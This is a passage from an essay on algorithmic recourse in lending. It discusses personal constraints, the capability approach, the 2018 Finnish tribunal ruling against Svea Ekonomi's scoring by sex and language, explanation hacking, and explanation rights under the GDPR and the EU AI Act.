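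Hard constraints protect people better but can leave them without usable advice. As the first section described, the search succeeded less often when applicants could change fewer features. When they could change one feature instead of four, the network's success rate fell from 99.9 to 83.6 per cent, and the share of realistic profiles fell much further, from 88.6 to 25.8 per cent. If the mother and the disabled worker answer honestly, the software may have no sensible advice for either. Getting no advice is still better than getting advice they can't follow, because it shows that they lack recourse.

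Accounting for personal constraints can also reveal unfairness that an ordinary audit would miss. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues let each person change only two features. These were more likely to be income and savings for people with a "privileged" profile, and the size and length of the loan for everyone else. The researchers assigned race at random, so it was unrelated to income or any other feature. They then gave the privileged profile to 90 per cent of white applicants and 5 per cent of non-white applicants. Recourse became harder and less realistic for non-white applicants, especially women.

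The researchers built this inequality into the simulation, so the result can't be used to estimate how large such gaps are among real borrowers. But it does show how an audit of overtime advice could go wrong. If women look after children more often than men, an audit that assumes everyone can work 50 hours a week could report equal recourse even though many mothers have none.

### Objections to relying on people's own answers

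People's answers may reflect hardship as much as their real options. After several failed applications for promotion, the mother may mark "become a manager" as impossible, although another employer would hire her. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people have scaled down to fit poor circumstances. Treating her answer as a hard constraint would make it permanent, because the software would never suggest management again. But a lender that overrode her answer would be claiming to know her prospects better than she does, and it would often be wrong. It would be safer to respect her answer, show her separately what she has ruled out, and let her change her mind.

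Asking applicants what they can change may intrude on their privacy even if the form requires no reasons. An applicant who says that he can change his job but not his hours has hinted at an illness or a caring duty, and the lender might treat that as a sign of risk. An independent adviser could collect the answers and run the search without passing them on. The lender might object that letting people explore many possible changes can reveal enough to reconstruct the model, a risk that Barocas and colleagues note.

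Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, since anyone who misstates their limits gets worse advice. They recognise that this could change if help depended on the answers. They also suggest that governments could share the burden when people have too few options. If governments did this, perhaps by subsidising childcare, applicants would have a reason to exaggerate their constraints.

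People's satisfaction with a personalised system does not prove that its advice is better. Budde and colleagues summarise research in which people were happier when they could state their preferences, although following those preferences did not consistently improve their reactions. Having a say can itself make a process seem fairer. They also report a study by Koh, Kim and Jo in which setting limits on features reduced people's frustration, while ranking features by priority took more mental effort. A short form that asks people only which changes are impossible for them may therefore be the best place to start.

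### Judging advice by what people are able to do

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, propose a standard that does not depend only on preferences. They first argue that recourse is a problem of recommendation, not explanation. An accurate explanation may not help the applicant, as earlier examples showed. Advice to earn more may help someone who was refused mainly because of age, but the applicant will not learn from it that age was the main reason. A lender should therefore judge advice by whether people can use it, and explain the decision separately.

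They explain what "can use it" means through the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed to assess how well people's lives are going. Functionings are the things people actually do and are, such as cycling or being healthy. Capabilities are the functionings a person has a real opportunity to achieve. Someone who could cycle but takes the bus has the capability without the functioning. How much a person can do with a given resource depends on conversion factors, which may be personal (such as a disability), social (such as discrimination) or environmental (such as the climate).

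The same offer of overtime therefore gives the three sales assistants different capabilities. The applicant with neither constraint can use it to qualify for the loan, so she has recourse even if she decides to keep her evenings free. The mother might be eager to work the extra hours, but she can't without affordable childcare, so on this view she has no recourse. A measure based on preferences could get both cases wrong, since it would record the first woman as unwilling and the mother as willing.

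Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also note that people's preferences can change once they see what a recommendation involves, and that beliefs about what they ought to do can keep them from seeing real options. They describe a woman who dismisses advice to get more education because her community would disapprove. It is hard to say whether she has the capability to follow the advice, because she could enrol but might lose the support of people she depends on. A causal model linking education to income would not include that loss.

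On this approach, people should receive several recommendations that differ in ways that matter to their lives. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien propose varying how long the steps take and what resources they require. The mother could receive one option for this year, such as a smaller loan, and another for when her child starts school and she can work more. In a survey they cite, only 16 of 60 recourse methods tried to provide varied recommendations, and most of those 16 measured variety by the distance between feature values. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien accept that too many options would overwhelm people.

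Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also object to the upper limit on effort that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose, beyond which a remedy would come with a warning instead of a recommendation. They argue that designers seldom know enough to call a step too hard for a particular person, and that discouraging it may lead people to underestimate themselves. Under both proposals the applicant can still see the option, so the remaining disagreement is about whether to attach a warning. It would be better to describe what the step involves, such as working 50 hours a week for a year, than to tell applicants that it is too much for them.

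The capability approach is hard to apply because lenders don't observe capabilities. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest looking for indicators, such as the income, education and life expectancy figures that the United Nations uses to compare countries. Such indicators might show that better-educated people are generally more able to follow advice, but not whether this mother can work on Thursday evenings. The lender would have to ask her, which brings back the problems of privacy and of answers shaped by hardship.

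They also suggest favouring recommendations that would most expand people's capabilities, which often means more income, more education or better health. This is reasonable for a public careers service, but a lender that recommended a degree for this reason to someone who needs a car by March would be putting its own view of a good life ahead of the applicant's request.

### Planning, trust and the people who are worst off

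Venkatasubramanian and Alfano ask why recourse is valuable, and begin with how people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family. A refusal at the first step upsets the whole plan, and algorithms and bureaucracies now control many of the steps. People have little reason to make such plans unless they can count on being able to recover from a setback.

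This kind of trust requires more than one successful appeal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow the idea of a robust good from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A friend favours you now and would still do so if circumstances changed, so friendship provides favour robustly. Recourse similarly provides the ability to reverse harmful decisions across a range of circumstances, including refusals that haven't happened yet. If a loan officer makes an exception for the mother, she gets this loan, but she can't count on another exception next time. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add the argument from dignity described earlier, so that their case does not rest only on the benefits of planning.

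If recourse is valuable because it supports planning, the recommended steps have to be compatible. Two features may each be actionable, but not both at once. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that someone could work overtime to pay off debt or leave work to take a master's degree, but could hardly do both. Advice from different institutions can also conflict. In their example, research universities tell an academic job seeker to publish more, while small teaching colleges tell the same person to stop publishing and teach.

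People also need to know how long advice stays valid. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that a recommendation should either hold indefinitely or carry an expiry date, and that anyone who meets its terms in time should get the promised decision even if the rules have tightened. If the rules have loosened, the applicant could benefit from the new ones. The third sales assistant could then spend a year working towards a promotion without worrying that the pass mark would rise. The lender would bear the risk that conditions change. The borrower might bear some too, if the lender has to honour a promise of a loan that she can no longer afford.

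Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give particular weight to people in precarious circumstances, for whom a small setback can mean losing a job or a home. They cite a US Federal Reserve report that 46 per cent of adults in 2015 could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. They also cite a New Jersey study in which 42 per cent of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45 per cent could not find another.

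For the same reason, they object to average costs, which suit the majority but can be wrong for everyone else. They would also allow a relative or an appointed representative to act for someone who can't easily do so alone. The disabled worker's sister could compare lenders and submit the new application for him. But she could not work his overtime, so a representative helps more with paperwork and negotiation than with changes to someone's working life.

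Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expect readers to object that recourse is a distraction, because fewer people would need it if fewer lived so close to disaster. Readers might also object that those who need recourse most have the least time and money to pursue it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano answer that societies can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. They add that recourse already exists and that the rich have more of it, since they can pay lawyers to contest parking tickets or use connections to get jobs.

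The reply is a good argument for sharing recourse more equally, but it does not justify every piece of advice that software labels as recourse. If the mother has to give up her evenings for a year to get a loan, she loses some of the time and security that recourse is supposed to protect. The same argument gives the lender a reason to look first at what it could change itself, such as the size of the loan or the repayment period.

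Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also propose counting how often even the easiest remedy exceeds the upper limit on effort. If it did so for 40% of the single parents a lender refused and 5% of the other applicants it refused, better-worded advice would do little for the parents. The lender would need to reconsider how it scores single parents, or a public body would need to help with costs such as childcare.

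## A credit refusal based on sex, language and residence: when advice is the wrong remedy

Advice is the wrong response when a lender had no right to refuse someone on the grounds it used, even if the advice suits the person's circumstances. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, a public body that can order organisations to stop discriminating, decided such a case in 2018. The lender had scored a man on four attributes, and he could have changed only one of them.

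### The refusal and the tribunal's order

In July 2015, the man tried to buy building materials on credit from an online shop, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused him. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an account by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area. When he asked why he had been refused, the company first replied that it did not have to give him reasons. It then said that it had relied on a statistical score, which could differ considerably from an applicant's real situation and might therefore seem unfair.

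Neither the company's own records nor the credit register showed any payment defaults, so the refusal rested on his score. The score depended on his age, sex, first language and place of residence, and nobody asked about his income. The scoring system calculated how common poor credit records were in each group and awarded points accordingly. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers received fewer than members of Finland's Swedish-speaking minority.

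He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year, failed to reach a settlement and took the case to the tribunal. The tribunal noted that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman, and also if his first language had been Swedish. Both counterfactual explanations were useless as advice but strong evidence that the company had treated him worse because of his sex and language.

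The tribunal found multiple discrimination, or discrimination on several grounds at once. It issued its decision on 21 March 2018, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish regulator's notice that the European Data Protection Board republished. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. The company had six months to comply, the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset reported. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did, so the decision is final.

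The company had defended its method on economic grounds. Its country manager, Pasi Väre, told MTV Uutiset that a lender must be free to choose its customers and that similar scoring was very common. In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, Ombudsman Kirsi Pimiä agreed that the practice was not exceptional, but she saw this as a reason for other lenders to review their procedures.

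*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) reports that the tribunal accepted part of the company's case, agreeing that lenders are in business to make a profit and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But the tribunal held that such a check must concern the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not base its decision solely on how other people with similar characteristics have behaved.

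That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a lender that used only income would still be relying on a model's generalisations from other people's records. But this applicant's income affects whether he can pay, unlike his first language. Sargeant and Magnusson ask whether a feature would belong in a true model of what leads people to repay. They argue that hair length would not, although it is strongly associated with sex in many cultures and so might help to predict default.

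### Which of the four attributes could he change?

| Attribute | Could he change it? | Could the lender properly ask him to? | The tribunal's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Not as a step towards a loan | No | EU law bars its use as a risk factor in financial services |
| First language | No, though he could learn Swedish | No | Scoring by language divides people along ethnic lines |
| Age | Only by waiting | No | Not a valid ground here, though it might be for young people with little credit history |
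| Residence | Yes, by moving | Disputed | The company had no evidence that his area revealed his own ability to pay |

The entry for language is based on the assumption that the score reflects a fact about him. If the scoring system took his language from an official register, he might have been able to change the register without speaking any Swedish. As with the job seeker who changes his name to Jared, his score would have risen although nothing relevant to the decision had changed.

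In Sargeant and Magnusson's account, the tribunal considered whether each attribute was relevant to repayment and whether the law allowed its use. Neither test depends on whether the man could change the attribute. His ability to move to a town therefore didn't weaken his complaint, whereas the Salvadoran taxi driver's ability to change jobs counted against his asylum claim.

Moving is the hardest of the four changes to classify. A mortgage applicant may welcome a suggestion to look in a cheaper district, but this man wanted a loan for building materials. If they were for his own home, moving would have defeated the purpose of the loan. A home in town might also have cost more, leaving him less money for repayments even as his score rose.

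Whether a company may suggest that a customer move seems to depend on whether the place itself affects the risk. Sargeant and Magnusson contrast flood insurance, where a postcode is informative about the land and past floods, with university admissions, where it has no bearing on merit and may be a proxy for race. An insurer can tell a customer that a house on higher ground would be cheaper to insure, because moving there would reduce the risk. Svea Ekonomi had no evidence that a borrower who moved from the country to a town would become more likely to repay.

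Accounts of the decision differ on how firmly the tribunal rejected a link between residence and repayment. Sargeant and Magnusson report that the company had not supplied evidence of such a link. According to AlgorithmWatch, the tribunal held that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. The narrower finding is easier to defend, since high local unemployment, for instance, could well affect repayment.

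An address can also reveal something about a protected attribute. According to MTV Uutiset, the Ombudsman had warned earlier that judging applicants by where they live could allow indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. If a lender gave low scores to districts where many immigrants live, advising applicants to move would amount to telling them how to avoid a penalty for their ethnicity.

### What recourse software might have told him

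An invented scorecard shows how advice could have helped the applicant and hidden the discrimination. Everyone starts with 40 points. The lender adds 10 for women, 10 for people whose first language is Swedish, 5 for living in a town and 5 for being 40 or over. Purchases of €1,000 or more require 50 points, and smaller ones require 40. A 35-year-old Finnish-speaking man who lives in the countryside and wants to spend €1,500 has 40 points, so the lender refuses him.

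| What would have had to differ | Points | Decision on the purchase | Would a typical action set allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a woman | 50 | Approve | No |
| His first language is Swedish | 50 | Approve | No |
| He lives in a town | 45 | Refuse | Possibly |
| He lives in a town and is 40 | 50 | Approve | Only if age can rise |
| He spends less than €1,000 | 40 | Approve | Yes |

With sex, language and age held constant, the software would recommend only the last change. The man could then buy €999 of materials on credit and pay the other €501 in cash. He would not learn that the lender would have financed the whole purchase for a woman with the same record.

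A careful, honest designer could have good reasons to leave sex and first language out of this action set, but doing so also removes evidence of discrimination from the applicant's letter. Evidence is lost in a similar way when an auditor rules out marriage.

A recourse audit could miss the problem too. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with this record each want to spend €1,500, and the lender refuses all the men and approves all the women. Ustun and colleagues, like Kavouras and colleagues, audit only people whom the model refuses. The auditor would find that every refused applicant has recourse, by cutting the purchase by about a third, and would have no refused women to compare with the men. Comparing approval rates, 0 per cent for men and 100 per cent for women, would reveal the discrimination.

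In the real case, the applicant could easily have been left with an incomplete reason. MTV Uutiset reported that he had understood that his place of residence decided the refusal. Väre said that the company had expressed itself badly and that residence was only one factor in the score. If the applicant had accepted the first explanation and looked no further, he would not have discovered the role of his sex and language.

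### Explanation hacking

Sullivan, who with Verreault-Julien had earlier argued that recourse is a matter of recommendation, takes the criticism further in *Explanation Hacking*, a chapter written with Kasirzadeh (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh 2024). They point out that a complex model can generate thousands of counterfactual explanations for a single refusal, so someone has to choose which ones to report. Whoever chooses explanations because people can act on them may pass over the features that mattered most.

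Their main example is a 65-year-old whom a bank's model refuses credit mainly because they are close to retirement. The model would have approved the applicant if they were five to ten years younger. It would also have approved them if they had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more. Only the second statement offers recourse, but it gives the applicant no reason to ask whether the bank should be using age in this way.

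Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this kind of selection to p-hacking, in which researchers keep changing which variables they compare, or when they stop collecting data, until a result looks statistically significant. Researchers can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. A company can likewise search possible explanations until it finds one that suits its interests, and it can give different people different explanations.

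The comparison is imperfect, because p-hacking tends to produce false findings, whereas each of the bank's counterfactual statements is true. The bank misleads the applicant by implying that the statement they receive is the reason for the refusal. Checking each explanation for accuracy would therefore not prevent explanation hacking. A regulator would also have to examine the explanations that the company left out.

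Whoever chooses the explanation can also steer what people do next. Advice to cut non-essential spending depends on someone's view of what is essential, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that church donations or family gatherings may be very important to an applicant. A lender could also steer people for profit, for instance by suggesting a longer repayment period, which brings in more interest, when a smaller purchase would also get the credit approved.

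They also object that advice can shift responsibility onto the wrong person. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the building materials broke safety rules. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there. The claim is true, and the tenants could follow the advice in their next flat, but it diverts attention from the landlord's breach of the rules. Telling the Finnish applicant to buy less would similarly have treated the size of his order as the problem.

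In the fire example, everyone knows who was at fault, whereas a refused applicant usually doesn't know whether the model is fair. Many refusals have ordinary reasons, such as large debts, and then the main reason and the useful advice may be the same. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the two can overlap. They worry that giving a recourse explanation presupposes a fair model, even though bias in such systems is well documented. An applicant who receives only advice can't tell whether their refusal had an ordinary reason.

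They propose that every automated decision should come with an explanation of its core reasons. They also want developers to "pre-register" how their software selects explanations, committing to a method in advance and keeping to it. Pre-registration would stop a lender from searching for a convenient explanation after each refusal. But it alone wouldn't have helped the man with the invented scorecard, because a lender could openly commit to reporting only actionable changes and then conceal the role of sex from every man it refused.

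The requirement to give core reasons would help him more, but it isn't always clear which reasons are core. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say they do not offer a method for finding them. On the invented scorecard, sex and language are worth 10 points each, so a notice that gave a single main reason would have to omit an equally important one. With only four attributes, the lender could list how many points the applicant received for each. That would be much harder to do clearly for a model with hundreds of features.

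### Why the applicant may still want advice

An applicant may reasonably care more about getting the building materials than about fixing the scorecard. The tribunal's decision came two years and eight months after the refusal, and neither a ban on the practice nor the threat of a fine would have paid for his order. An offer of credit for a smaller purchase might have helped him the same day. Withholding such an offer to give him a stronger reason to complain would be using him as a means of reforming the lender.

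Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would let lenders give advice alongside the core reasons, as long as they call it a recommendation and not an explanation. This largely answers the objection that people need help now, but how the lender combines the advice with the reasons matters.

Someone who gets a smaller loan may see little point in pursuing a complaint. Contesting a decision can take years, as it did for this applicant even though a public official investigated for him. But his complaint led to an order against a practice that affected other customers, whereas following advice would have left the scoring rule in place. A lender that offers a smaller loan should therefore tell the applicant that accepting it does not affect their right to contest the original refusal.

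The lender should also check the refusal before it sends any advice. It could rerun the application with only the sex changed, and then with only the language changed, which is the comparison the tribunal relied on. If either change reversed the decision, an employee could reassess the applicant without those attributes. On the invented scorecard, this check would reveal the problem before anyone suggested buying less. Discrimination through a stand-in such as an address would still go undetected.

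Winning a complaint does not guarantee credit either. Nobody had assessed the Finnish applicant's finances, so a lawful assessment might have ended in a refusal. But that assessment would have had to use the kinds of information the tribunal considered relevant, including income, spending, debts, assets and employment. If the applicant had been refused on that basis, recourse advice on these matters would have been appropriate.

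Finnish lenders can now consult a register, so it is harder for them to argue that they can't investigate someone's finances in detail while that person waits at an online checkout. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), expects lenders offering the types of credit it reviewed to use at least the register's data on a consumer's income over the past 12 months and on their existing credit. It found that all the lenders already used the income data appropriately, but some did not use the data on existing credit.

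### The right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, two months after the tribunal's decision. It allows people to contest certain fully automated decisions and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, a different official from the one who took the discrimination case, applied the regulation to Svea Ekonomi in 2019. The company had been using an upper age limit, although age alone does not show whether someone can pay. The Ombudsman ordered the company to change its assessments and explain to the complainant how its automated decisions worked.

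In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

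The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the company had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

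The court also said that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It did not require that the person be able to make the change, or that a company could properly ask for it. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had listed date of birth, address and sex among the data to be disclosed. A statement such as "We would have approved a woman with your record" could therefore satisfy the ruling.

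Such a statement also serves what the court held to be the main purpose of this right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that removed sex, language and age from its explanations because nobody can act on them would make that harder. The applicant would need the explanation to learn what the lender had done, and could then argue under equality law that it was unlawful.

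The ruling still leaves some room for explanation hacking. A national court "could" accept a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment does not require every company to provide one or specify which of the many possible differences a company should report. However, a letter that mentioned only the size of the purchase would probably fall short, because the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had used his sex and language.

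Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

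It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its provisions, including this one. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that the postponement does not affect it. A lender could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems should not begin before the main rules for them. A cautious applicant would not count on Article 86 before December 2027.

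Article 86 does not require organisations to suggest any change. Like the US rules on reasons for refusal, both European rights entitle people to information even when they can't act on it. A lender could comply with both by explaining in full that an applicant's sex and language had lowered his score, without offering him any way to get the loan. The explanation would still give him what he needed to challenge the refusal.
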